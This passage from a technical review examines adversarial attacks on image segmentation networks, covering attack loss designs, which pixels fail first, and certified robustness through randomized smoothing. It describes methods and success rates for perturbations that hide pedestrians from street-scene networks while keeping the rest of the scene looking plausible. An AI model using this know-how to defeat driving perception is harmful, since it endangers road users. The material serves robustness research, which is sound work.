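The study's most robust networks, trained on Pascal VOC, did well on clean images but still segmented large objects better than small ones under attack. For one of them, the attack reduced the usual mIoU, which pools pixel counts over all images, from 72.1% to 32.8%. The average of the per-image scores fell much further, from 74.1% to 13.2%, because it weights every image equally, whereas one large bird can outweigh many small ones in the pooled score. The label maps supported this explanation. In one example, the attack deleted the small birds completely but left much of a large one.

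### When the attacker wants to keep the layout

The attacks discussed so far are designed to cause as many wrong labels as possible. Chen, Wang and Crandall observe in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2022) that such attacks often damage the label map so badly that they are easy to spot. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from a braking system without raising suspicion has good reason to leave the labels for the rest of the street unchanged.

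In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) showed how to remove people from a network's segmentation while preserving most of the remaining scene. They ran an FCN-8s network on half-resolution Cityscapes images and used its own prediction, with the people edited out, as a dynamic target. They computed a separate perturbation for each image in small steps that moved the output towards this target. With a perturbation budget of about 10/255, they hid more than 85% of the person pixels and preserved the predictions for more than 97% of the other pixels.

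Another experiment kept the perturbation only on the people. In the example shown, most of the person pixels still disappeared. Across the validation images, this restricted version hid fewer people than the full perturbation at small budgets but about as many at larger ones, and it preserved the background better. The part of the perturbation that lies on a person therefore accounts for much of the effect, though at small budgets the attack also depends on perturbing the surroundings.

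Metzen and colleagues also wanted a single pattern that would hide pedestrians in frames the attacker had never seen, which proved harder. They averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images that contained pedestrians. To keep the pattern from overfitting to those images, they made it from two copies of the same 512 by 512 pixel square, which together cover the frame.

They also had to decide how much a pedestrian pixel should count compared with a background pixel. With equal weights, the attack hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. As they gave more weight to pedestrians, the attack hid more of the pedestrian pixels but preserved less of the background. They settled on a weight of 0.9999 for pedestrians and 0.0001 for the background, which gave the results mentioned earlier, with 92% of pedestrian pixels hidden and 86% of the background preserved.

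Two details of the method probably explain why the background survived despite having so little weight in the loss. The loss ignores any pixel that already has its target label with more than 75% confidence, so a pedestrian no longer affects the loss once the attack has hidden it with that confidence. The update also uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a very small background term can cause a full-sized step when no other term opposes it. The attack could therefore repair the background wherever it had already hidden the pedestrians.

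The result also depended on the perturbation budget. On new images, the pattern hid 34% of the pedestrian pixels at 2/255 and 81% at 5/255, but doubling the budget from 10/255 to 20/255 brought almost no further gain. Metzen and colleagues also admit that the output looked patchy enough to make a careful observer suspicious.

Chen and colleagues trained a second network to generate a perturbation for each image, again limited to 10 grey levels. On Cityscapes, it changed 75% of the pixels labelled as people or riders to other classes and preserved 91% of the remaining labels. The same method added people who were not there at 91% of the intended pixels and preserved 93% of the other labels. Removing people in one place and adding them in another was harder, succeeding for 68% of the intended pixels and preserving 89% of the other labels. On two other collections of street images, the perturbations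 preserved between 85% and 97% of the labels outside the target. A much larger generator raised the overall success rate for removing people on Cityscapes to 96%.

In all these cases, the layout survives because the attacker optimizes a loss that favors keeping it. Metzen and colleagues' static-target pattern instead replaces the layout, using the correct label map of one frame from Mönchengladbach as the target. They computed the pattern on all 2,975 training images in 60 steps, without weights or repeating squares. The match with the target was 61% at 2/255, 80% at 5/255, 91% at 10/255 and 96% at 20/255. When they added the pattern to frames from CamVid, another driving dataset, the match was still 78%.

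When enlarged, the pattern looks like a faint drawing of the target street, with mostly horizontal and vertical lines where the target has buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues fed the pattern alone to the network, the output strongly resembled the target scene. They suggest that the attack exploits the network's ability to recognise things at low as well as high contrast. Weak local lines and textures were enough to replace the layout of a whole scene in the network's output, even though a person would still mainly see the real street. Damage to edges and textures may therefore not be a separate kind of failure from damage to layout.

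### What an accuracy of zero leaves open

Nearly all the figures above are scores for whole images, and these scores don't show whether the layout survives. An attack that turned all road into pavement, all buildings into walls and all cars into trucks would reduce accuracy to zero but leave every outline in place. Accuracy would also be zero if an attack labelled the entire frame "train" in a street without trains, but then nothing of the scene would be left. Matyasko and colleagues found that the correct labels disappear at one grey level, but their results are compatible with either outcome.

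Researchers could tell the two apart by publishing a table of which classes turned into which, or by comparing the outlines of the predicted regions with the true ones while ignoring the class names. The Cityscapes studies discussed here do neither for their untargeted attacks. They show the layout only in example pictures, which may not be typical. Metzen and colleagues do better than most by showing the best case, the worst case and a randomly chosen frame for each of their two attacks.

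The evidence also has a gap at the smallest perturbation budgets. In the tests of Matyasko and colleagues, the ordinary PSPNet had already failed almost completely at 0.25/255, the smallest budget they tried. At some budget below that, some pixels must fail while others do not. Tests in that range could show whether outlines fail before the middle of the road does.

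## Which pixels fail first, and how does the attack's loss decide it?

Each step of a PGD attack follows the gradient of the loss summed over all pixels. The pixels that contribute most to that gradient largely determine how the image changes. Other pixels' labels change only if the same perturbation happens to affect them. Which pixels fail first therefore depends on the loss function as well as the network.

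### The trouble with averaging

Attackers usually start from cross-entropy, the loss that segmentation networks normally minimise during training. The softmax function converts the 19 scores at a pixel into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy at that pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It is close to zero when $p$ is near one and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

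The attacker wants to lower the score of the correct class at each pixel. Under cross-entropy, the loss rises at a rate of $1-p$ as that score falls, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. This rate determines how strongly the pixel influences the attack.

In a street scene, a network might give the correct class a probability of 0.99 at a pixel in the middle of the road, 0.5 at a pixel on a pole and 0.01 at a pixel on the pavement. The pole pixel is still labelled correctly, but the pavement pixel is already wrong. The push from the attack's loss at each pixel is one minus the correct class's probability, which gives 0.01 for the road, 0.5 for the pole and 0.99 for the pavement. About two thirds of the total push therefore falls on the pavement pixel, where the attacker has nothing left to gain.

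This can even protect the other pixels from the attack. Suppose that brightening one value in the image would lower the correct score at the pavement pixel, and darkening it would lower the correct score at the pole pixel by the same amount. The pavement pixel's push of 0.99 outweighs the pole pixel's push of 0.5, so the attack brightens the value by a full step and makes the pole pixel harder to flip.

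The waste also grows as the attack succeeds. If nine tenths of the pixels were like the pavement pixel and the rest like the pole pixel, about 95% of the push would fall on pixels that were already wrong. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked the loss during PGD attacks and found that wrong pixels came to dominate it. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it produces only one label and the attacker can stop once it is wrong.

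Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the argument from the correct class to all $K$ class scores. They proved that the length $g$ of the cross-entropy gradient at a pixel satisfies

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; g^2 \;\le\; (1-p) + (1-p)^2$$

Both limits rise as $p$ falls, so the most confidently wrong pixels have the most influence.

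### Giving less weight to wrong pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the loss into a part for the pixels that are still correct and a part for those that are already wrong:

$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{\text{correct}} L_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step, only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. By the last step, correctly and wrongly classified pixels have nearly equal weight, as in plain PGD.

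The schedule gradually returns misclassified pixels to the loss because later changes to the image may make them correct again if the attack ignores them. Gu and colleagues found that this did more damage than ignoring those pixels throughout or giving them a fixed weight of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

*RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) further divides the wrong pixels into those that were wrong before the attack began and those that flipped during it. (The paper calls the flipped pixels the "Boundary Region", referring to the network's decision boundary, not the outlines of objects.) The attack ran for 100 steps against PSPNet on Pascal VOC with a budget of about 8/255. Attacking only the pixels that had stayed correct so far reduced mIoU to 2.65%. Attacking the flipped pixels as well reduced it to 0.65%. Adding the initially wrong pixels instead gave 2.97%, a slightly weaker attack than leaving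 them out. In a separate test with plain PGD, fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels became correct over 100 steps. An attacker can therefore mostly ignore the pixels that were wrong from the start, but needs to keep attacking those that flip.

SegPGD's weighting has an abrupt jump. A pixel whose correct class is barely ahead gets a weight of $1-\lambda_t$, and one whose correct class is barely behind gets $\lambda_t$. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and a list that has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With $\mathbf{p}$ as the list of predicted probabilities, the weight is

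$$w = \frac{p}{\|\mathbf{p}\|_2}$$

CosPGD's weight is close to 1 at the road pixel and about 0.01 at the pavement pixel. In tests on Pascal VOC, the gradient changed direction less often from step to step with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD. After 100 steps at about 8/255, DeepLabv3 had an mIoU of 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD.

Croce and colleagues tried two other losses. Their masked cross-entropy simply drops every pixel that is wrong at the current step. The other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in this case the prediction and the correct label. Its push on the correct score works out as

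$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)\,\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

which shrinks to zero as $p$ does. Confidently wrong pixels thus fade out of the calculation without a mask.

The masked loss is the same as SegPGD with $\lambda_t$ fixed at zero, which Gu and colleagues had found to work poorly. Yet when Croce and colleagues compared five single attacks on Pascal VOC and ADE20K, the masked loss gave the lowest accuracy in 11 of 18 cases. The optimiser probably explains much of the conflict. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels within a budget of eight. With steps that coarse, a pixel can easily cross the decision boundary and come back. Croce and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. They also started with twice the permitted budget, then reduced it to one and a half times and finally to the permitted size, because attacks that kept to the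 permitted budget throughout sometimes got stuck.

Croce and colleagues adapted the masked loss to lower mIoU rather than accuracy. A class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, because the two fractions have the same numerator and IoU's denominator is at least as large. The average of those shares over all classes is therefore an upper limit on mIoU. To lower that limit, they divided each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that pixels from rare classes count for more. Against a robust Pascal VOC network at 12/255, this balanced loss left 36.9% accuracy and 6.7% mIoU, while the ordinary masked loss left 31.5% and 10.3%. On a street scene, the balanced loss would put less weight on the road and more on classes with few pixels, such as poles and traffic lights, so the attacker's choice of which score to lower partly determines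 which classes fail.

Croce and colleagues combined the Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced attacks in SEA, a test that runs all three for 300 steps. For accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image. Because mIoU depends on all the images together, SEA searches for a damaging combination by switching attacks one image at a time. On the same network and budget, it reduced accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, both lower than any of the three attacks achieved alone.

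### A dial for confidence

Matyasko and colleagues used a loss with an adjustable number $q$, which moves the attack's focus between more and less confident pixels. It is known as Tsallis cross-entropy:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$, so the push on the correct score is $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. With $q=0$, the push is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 at the road pixel, 0.25 at the pole pixel and 0.01 at the pavement pixel. The pole pixel gets about 93% of the total push, compared with a third under cross-entropy.

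Setting the derivative of the push to zero gives the probability at which it is largest:

$$p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at 0.5 for $q=0$ and at 0.75 for $q=-2$, and it moves to zero as $q$ approaches 1. Matyasko and colleagues derived this location from a lower bound on the gradient over all class scores, but it is exact for the gradient with respect to the correct class's score alone.

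No single value of $q$ worked best everywhere. On the DDC-AT version of PSPNet for Cityscapes, accuracy was lowest with $q=-2$ at 0.25/255 and with $q=-1$ at 0.5/255 and 1/255. At 1/255, $q=-1$ left 4.1% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for cross-entropy. Combining several fixed values with the SEA procedure lowered accuracy to 2.0%. Matyasko and colleagues took this as a sign that different values of $q$ expose different groups of pixels. But SEA picks one attack per image, so the result directly shows only that the best $q$ varies between images.

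Their final attack, TsallisPGD, raises $q$ steadily from $-2$ to 1 during the run. They chose this range from six candidates on held-out images, then used it unchanged in every test.

### Comparing the losses fairly

Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with the stronger optimiser but ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, so part of the advantage they report may come from the optimiser rather than the losses. Matyasko and colleagues later gave all the attacks the same optimiser. Both groups tested a robust Pascal VOC network at 12/255, and both measured 31.5% accuracy under the masked loss. Under CosPGD, Croce and colleagues measured 56.6% and Matyasko and colleagues 34.6%. The two implementations may differ in other details, but most of this 22-point gap probably comes from the optimiser.

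The table combines the three-pixel example with the Cityscapes results of Matyasko and colleagues. The shares follow from the formulas above. For SegPGD and TsallisPGD, whose weights change during the attack, the shares are for the halfway point. The CosPGD shares are calculated by treating the weight as fixed within a step and assuming that two other classes split the remaining probability equally at the pole pixel.

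| Attack loss | Share of push at road pixel (%) | At pole pixel (%) | At wrong pavement pixel (%) | Accuracy left, ordinary PSPNet, 0.25/255 (%) | Accuracy left, DDC-AT PSPNet, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 33 | 66 | 22.1 | 16.2 |
| SegPGD | 1 | 60 | 39 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2 | 84 | 14 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| CosPGD | 2 | 95 | 2 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| TsallisPGD | 5 | 94 | 1 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
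| Masked | 2 | 98 | 0 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

On the ordinary network, the less a loss pushes on the misclassified pavement pixel, the lower the accuracy after the attack. The losses rank in nearly the same order on the DDC-AT network, except for TsallisPGD. Three made-up pixels can't prove the cause, but the pattern suggests that attacks get stronger mostly by pushing less on pixels that are already misclassified. How an attack divides its push among the correct pixels seems to matter less.

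TsallisPGD had the best average rank across the 21 combinations of dataset, network and budget that Matyasko and colleagues tested. On Cityscapes, however, the masked loss reduced accuracy at least as much as TsallisPGD in five of the six combinations.

Croce and colleagues conjectured that masked losses work better at large budgets, where flipped pixels are far past the decision boundary and rarely revert. At small budgets many pixels stay close to the boundary, so a loss that balances all pixels should work better. Their own results mostly fit this, but the Cityscapes results do not. On Cityscapes, the masked loss reduced accuracy more than the Jensen-Shannon loss did at every budget, including 0.25/255 on the DDC-AT network, where more than 60% of the pixels stayed correct.

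### Weak pixels or resistant ones?

These attacks are stronger because they ignore pixels that are already misclassified and concentrate on those still classified correctly. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead argue that an attacker should first find the weakest of the correct pixels, which they expect near object boundaries, in complex textures and on small objects. Segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so errors at the weak pixels should help to flip the labels of their more stable neighbours.

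Their attack, EroSeg, initially includes only correct pixels with a confidence below 0.8. (Confidence here is the probability of the predicted class, which for a correct pixel is $p$.) The threshold then rises with each step $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

EroSeg also weights object pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3. On Pascal VOC, it reduced mIoU below 3% within ten steps and outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD. The comparison did not include the masked, Jensen-Shannon or Tsallis losses.

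To support the focus on weak pixels, Song and colleagues compared three versions of an attack, which targeted correct pixels with a confidence of 1, correct pixels with a lower confidence, and all pixels. They report that attacking the fully confident pixels had "minimal effect", and conclude that an attacker needs to consider confidence.

Cross-entropy would produce that result even if the confident pixels were easy to flip. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. This is almost zero when $p$ is close to 1, so an attack restricted to confident pixels has little gradient to follow. A fairer test would use a loss such as the logit margin, whose slope is the same however confident the network is. The experiment also sorted pixels by confidence, not position, so it can't show that the weak ones lie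 along boundaries.

Song and colleagues also found that attacking only the object pixels worked better than attacking the whole image. This may be partly because mIoU is an average over the 21 Pascal VOC classes and background is only one of them, so an attacker who concentrates on objects can lower the scores of the other 20.

RP-PGD's weights are evidence against this view, although the name of its "Boundary Region" may suggest otherwise. In a 100-step attack, the weight of the pixels that have stayed correct falls from 0.995 to 0.5, while the weight of the flipped pixels rises from 0 to 0.495. The pixels that are still correct therefore always have the highest weight. Zhang and colleagues also added a term that acts on the network's internal features. For each class, it averages the features of the pixels that are still correct, then makes the averages of different classes more alike.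 Adding this term lowered mIoU only slightly on an ordinary PSPNet, from 0.61% to 0.48%, but by more on an adversarially trained one, from 9.83% to 7.69%.

### Easy pixels first, resistant ones later

EroSeg and the masked loss are more similar in practice than their descriptions suggest. EroSeg's threshold rises from 0.91 after one step to 0.96 after two and above 0.99 after five. From then on, EroSeg includes nearly every correctly classified pixel where cross-entropy has a noticeable gradient, so it acts much like the masked loss with extra weight on objects.

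TsallisPGD initially puts little pressure on very confident pixels. At the start, when $q=-2$, the push is about 0.06 for a pixel with $p=0.5$, 0.11 for one with 0.75, 0.07 for one with 0.9 and only 0.001 for one with 0.999. So EroSeg and TsallisPGD both begin with correct pixels that the network classifies with some uncertainty. EroSeg's threshold then moves up towards certainty, while the probability at which TsallisPGD pushes hardest moves down. Both attacks are strong, so the order may not matter much, but these experiments don't compare them directly.

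Confident pixels can also become easier targets without the attack singling them out. If a step aimed mainly at other pixels lowers the road pixel's probability from 0.99 to 0.9, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to its correct-class logit grows tenfold in magnitude, from 0.01 to 0.1. Errors could then appear to spread from less confident pixels to more confident ones even if the less confident pixels had no effect on their neighbours.

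This would also help explain why a weak attack can seem to damage only edges. If the network is least certain along outlines, an attack that stops after a few steps will mostly flip pixels there, while a longer attack with the same budget might also reach the interiors.

The last pixels to survive aren't necessarily the ones the network was surest of, however. Pixels can also survive because the attack spreads their correct label to other parts of the image. In a Pascal VOC example from Agnihotri and colleagues, PGD and SegPGD, after 40 steps, gave most of the image the label of a class that was present, so the region that belonged to that class kept its correct label. CosPGD changed that region as well.

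To test whether boundaries fail first, researchers could record the attack step at which each pixel's predicted label first changes, and whether it changes back. They could then plot that step against the pixel's distance from the nearest boundary in the correct label map. Models tend to be less certain about boundary pixels even before the attack, so the useful comparison is between pixels with the same logit margin on the clean image. If boundary pixels still flip earlier, their position matters apart from that initial uncertainty.

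A similar comparison could test whether errors spread to neighbouring pixels. If they do, then among pixels with equal margins and equal distances from a boundary, those next to a flipped pixel should flip sooner than those whose neighbours are all still correct. But neighbouring pixels might also flip together simply because their predictions depend on much the same part of the image. A better experiment would leave a small patch of pixels out of the loss and check whether they are misclassified when the attack flips the pixels around them.

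Researchers would need to repeat these measurements with several losses, since each loss weights pixels differently. They could also attack each pixel separately and find the smallest perturbation budget at which it can fail. The order of failure would then depend far less on how the loss weights pixels against each other.

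## Are object boundaries more fragile than interiors?

Along a row of pixels running from a car onto the road beside it, the network scores "car" higher on the car and "road" higher on the road, so the difference between the two scores changes sign somewhere in between. If no third class competes and the network puts the outline in the right place, the logit margin is the size of that difference and shrinks towards zero as the row approaches the outline from either side. This is the main reason to expect boundaries to fail first.

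The width of the weak strip depends on how abruptly the scores change. A network that switched from a lead of 10 for "car" to a lead of 10 for "road" between two neighbouring pixels would have no weak pixels. In real networks the scores change more gradually, because they are typically computed on a coarse grid that is then enlarged. If the switch happens between two grid cells that are eight pixels apart in the full image, and the decoder interpolates linearly, the difference between the "car" and "road" scores changes by 2.5 per pixel.

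### From a rim to the whole object

Let $m_i$ be the margin at pixel $i$ and $\nabla m_i$ its gradient with respect to the brightness values of the image. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$m_i(x+\delta) \approx m_i(x) + \nabla m_i(x)\cdot\delta$$

Under an l-infinity budget, the most damaging $\delta$ moves every value by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. This lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the l-1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values. To first order, then, an attacker can flip the pixel when

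$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla m_i\|_1 > m_i$$

The left side is the largest drop in the margin that the budget allows. With an l-2 budget, the l-2 norm of the gradient replaces the l-1 norm.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the margin rises by 2 per pixel inward from the edge of a car until it reaches a plateau of 10. Measured at the pixel centres, the margins are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and 10 everywhere further in. If a perturbation lowers the margin by 4 at every pixel, it flips the predicted labels only in a band two pixels wide along the edge, whereas a uniform drop of 12 flips the whole car.

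The change from losing part of an object to losing all of it is sudden. If the car is a rectangle of 100 by 60 pixels, a drop of 4 flips 10% of its pixels, a drop of 9.5 flips 25%, and a drop of 10.5 flips all of them. An object too thin to have an interior never reaches the plateau, so a smaller drop flips all of it.

Because the drop is proportional to the budget, the same network can fail only at the edges under one budget and everywhere under a budget three times as large. If a quarter of a grey level produced the drop of 12, the two-pixel rim would appear at about a twelfth of a grey level, well below the smallest budget that Matyasko and colleagues tried on Cityscapes.

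### Where this picture can go wrong

The illustration assumes that the gradient has the same norm at every pixel. But the budget needed to flip a pixel depends on the ratio of its margin to its gradient norm, and a large margin can come with a large gradient. A boundary pixel with a margin of 3 and a norm of 10 flips at a budget of 0.3, while an interior pixel with a margin of 10 and a norm of 50 flips at 0.2. The size of the margin means little by itself, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin and gradient ten times as large without making any pixel harder to flip.

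The picture also assumes that one perturbation works on all pixels at once, which is doubtful near an outline. Where a car pixel sits next to a road pixel, the car pixel's margin is its "car" score minus its "road" score, and the road pixel's margin is the reverse. If the scores at both pixels respond to the image in much the same way, a perturbation that favours "road" flips the car pixel but makes the road pixel harder to flip. The outline moves, and only the pixels on one side of it become wrong. To flip both sides, the attacker has to bring in a third class or find a pattern whose effect reverses within a pixel or two.

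Pixels inside the car don't have this conflict. They share a correct class and probably many of the same competing classes, so a perturbation that lowers the margin at one pixel may well lower it at the others. Interior pixels may start with larger margins but be easier to flip together. The margin argument gives a good reason to expect boundaries to be weaker than interiors, but it can't establish how much weaker.

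The condition is also only a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small perturbations.

### Certifying labels with noise

Attacks are poorly suited to comparing the fragility of boundaries and interiors, since a pixel that keeps its label under one attack may change under a better one. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no perturbation within a given radius can change the label.

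Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, extended such proofs to large segmentation networks. They adapted randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had used for image classifiers in 2019. The procedure makes many copies of the image and adds different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the brightness values of each. The network labels every copy, and at each pixel the copies vote. If the leading class has a true probability above a threshold $\tau$ of winning a vote, the pixel keeps that label. Otherwise the method abstains. For every pixel that keeps its label, no perturbation smaller in l-2 norm than

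$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $\tau$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, it is 0.67, and $R$ is 0.17.

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a class can't lose much of its vote. In the worst case, a shift of length $R$ reduces the leading class's share of the vote from $\tau$ to one half.

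This test is closely related to the margin condition. To first order, the noise changes the margin at pixel $i$ by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla m_i\|_2$. The correct class then wins with a probability above $\tau$ exactly when

$$\frac{m_i}{\|\nabla m_i\|_2} > R$$

which is the condition for a pixel to survive an l-2 attack of size $R$. So abstentions should roughly mark the pixels whose margin is small for their gradient. The agreement can only be rough, because noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, far outside the range in which a gradient describes the network.

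A single certificate for the whole label map could be no stronger than its weakest pixel, and among two million pixels some are always unstable. Abstaining on those pixels avoids this problem, which image classifiers don't have. With a 0.1% chance of error at each pixel, a frame could also contain about 2,000 false certificates, so Fischer and colleagues tightened the test to keep the chance of even one in the frame below 0.1%.

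On full-size Cityscapes images, an ordinary HRNet labelled 97% of pixels correctly, and one trained on noisy images labelled 91% correctly. A smoothed version of the noise-trained network certified correct labels for 88% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. In the example that Fischer and colleagues chose to introduce the method, the smoothed network abstains where classes meet. On the same frame, a 100-step PGD attack with an l-2 budget of 0.16 made the ordinary HRNet produce a label map very different from the correct one.

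Both numbers are tiny for an image of this size. A perturbation of 0.17, spread evenly over the frame, changes each brightness value by about 0.017 of a grey level. The smallest l-infinity budget that Matyasko and colleagues tested, a quarter of a grey level, allows changes about 15 times as large. These certificates therefore give no protection against the attacks in those tests, but they are useful for comparing pixels.

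### How often boundaries and interiors fail the test

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*. For Cityscapes, they used Fischer and colleagues' noise-trained HRNet on unscaled images, with the same noise, threshold and radius. They classed pixels as boundary pixels if they were near a label change in the correct label map, using a margin of 10 pixels, and counted abstentions over the first 100 images of each dataset.

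On Cityscapes, the method abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of interior pixels. Boundary pixels were thus nearly four times as likely to be unstable, which supports the margin argument.

The overall rate was 7.3%, and from this it is possible to work out how common boundary pixels are. If $b$ is their share of the image,

$$19.3\,b + 5.1\,(1-b) = 7.3$$

which gives a $b$ of about 15%. Boundary pixels therefore account for about 41% of the abstentions. The other 59% lie further inside regions, where each pixel is safer but there are far more of them.

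The table gives the same figures for the other datasets. ACDC contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and the other two contain everyday photographs. The last two columns follow from the equation above, so they are approximate.

| Dataset | Abstained, boundary pixels (%) | Abstained, interior pixels (%) | Boundary share of all pixels (%) | Boundary share of abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
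| Cityscapes | 19.3 | 5.1 | 15 | 41 |
| ACDC | 35.0 | 20.2 | 11 | 17 |
| PASCAL-Context | 26.8 | 20.0 | 9 | 11 |
| COCO-Stuff | 26.4 | 20.5 | 20 | 25 |

Boundary pixels are less stable in every dataset. The gap is 14 or 15 percentage points on the two sets of street scenes and 6 or 7 on the everyday photographs. Cityscapes stands out only in relative terms, with boundary pixels nearly four times as likely to be unstable as interior ones, compared with less than twice as likely in the other datasets. The comparison with ACDC is the most useful because Anani and colleagues ran the same network on both datasets without retraining it. Abstention rates were 15 or 16 percentage points higher in ACDC's scenes of bad weather and darkness, both at boundaries and in interiors. This nearly doubled the rate at boundaries and quadrupled it in interiors. Most of the new instability is in interiors because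 they cover most of the image. Margins can account for this if difficult conditions reduce them in interiors as well as at boundaries. However, bad weather and darkness are not adversarial attacks, and the two datasets may differ in other ways.

Anani and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce abstentions. Where the two leading classes for a pixel are close, their method tries to certify a broader label, such as "vehicle" when the prediction wavers between car and truck. On Cityscapes, this lowered the abstention rate from 19.3% to 13.7% at boundaries and from 5.1% to 3.7% in interiors, a reduction of between a quarter and a third in both. A good part of the instability is therefore doubt between related classes, and its share is about the same at boundaries as in interiors. For other unstable pixels, the prediction wavered between building and vegetation or between building and person, which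 often stand next to or in front of one another in a street.

### What an abstention does and doesn't mean

Boundaries are hard to label even in undisturbed images, which could explain much of the gap. Figures from Anani and colleagues allow a rough check. On Cityscapes, their method certified correct labels for 71% of boundary pixels and 92% of interior pixels. After subtracting abstentions, about 10% of boundary pixels and 3% of interior pixels have labels that are certified but wrong, assuming both rates count the same pixels. These labels are certified not to change under small perturbations, so instability can't explain the errors. The errors are more than three times as common at boundaries, nearly the same ratio as for abstentions. The high abstention rate at boundaries may therefore mostly reflect the network's generally worse performance there.

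The overall scores also suggest that most abstentions don't fall on correctly labelled pixels. The noise-trained network labelled 90% of Cityscapes pixels correctly without smoothing, and the smoothed version gave certified correct labels to 89%, though it abstained on 7%. If the abstentions had fallen mainly on correct pixels, the score would have dropped by more than one point. Fischer and colleagues concluded from their own results that abstentions mostly fall on wrongly labelled areas or on classes that the evaluation ignores. A high abstention rate at outlines is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an attacker could turn correct boundary labels into wrong ones.

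The method can also abstain because its statistical test is strict. Anani and colleagues divided the permitted error of 0.1% equally among all the pixels in a frame. Their main results at the 75% threshold use 100 noisy copies, and a Cityscapes pixel then needs at least 98 matching votes before the test accepts that its true share exceeds 75%. A pixel that keeps its label under noise 95% of the time would fail this test about seven times out of eight.

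When Massena and colleagues ran the method on Cityscapes at the same radius, certified accuracy was 38.9% with 60 copies and 84.8% with 120. The two runs also differed in noise level, because the researchers chose the best level separately for each number of copies, and it was lower with 120. Still, the amount of computing affects how many pixels look unstable.

The method abstains when it finds no proof of stability, which does not show that an attack exists. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which certifies segmentation differently, labels such pixels "unknown" and attributes them partly to its own conservative calculation. The rates above all describe a network trained on noise, and an ordinary network could have a different balance between boundaries and interiors.

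### When the noise gets stronger

On the margin explanation, damage should start at object boundaries and then reach interiors. Anani and colleagues did not repeat the boundary count at other noise levels, but their overall figures give a minimum for how much of the interior was affected. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, twice the level used in training, the smoothed network gave certified correct labels to only 41% of Cityscapes pixels. It abstained on 26%, so about a third of the pixels had a stable but wrong label. Boundary pixels are only about 15% of the image, so even if all of them were among the 59% without a certified correct label, about half of the interior pixels must have been too.

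A network that was not trained on noise fails at lower noise levels. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) smoothed an ordinary BiSeNet that divides photographs of faces into parts. Its certified accuracy was 94.3% at $\sigma = 0.02$ and 90.5% at 0.1, but only 26.9% at 0.5. This pattern fits the idea that boundaries fail first and interiors hold until the noise is much stronger. However, they tested no noise levels between 0.1 and 0.5, so accuracy may have fallen more gradually than these numbers suggest. Faces are also much simpler scenes than streets.

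Shrinking the image before labelling it protects the interior but loses some detail. In tests by Fischer and colleagues, the method at $\sigma = 0.5$ certified correct labels for 34% of Cityscapes pixels at full size and 82% when the frames were reduced to a quarter of their width and height. Shrinking averages out much of the noise, but it also blurs outlines and removes small objects, and the noise-trained network's mIoU on clean images fell from 57% to 42%.

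### Certificates that follow the margin

Another kind of certificate uses the margin directly. Massena and colleagues built a version of DeepLabV3 in which no layer can lengthen a change in its input. The whole network then has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that the l-2 length of the change in its output is never more than $L$ times the length of the change in the image. For a correctly labelled pixel, the certified radius is

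$$R_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

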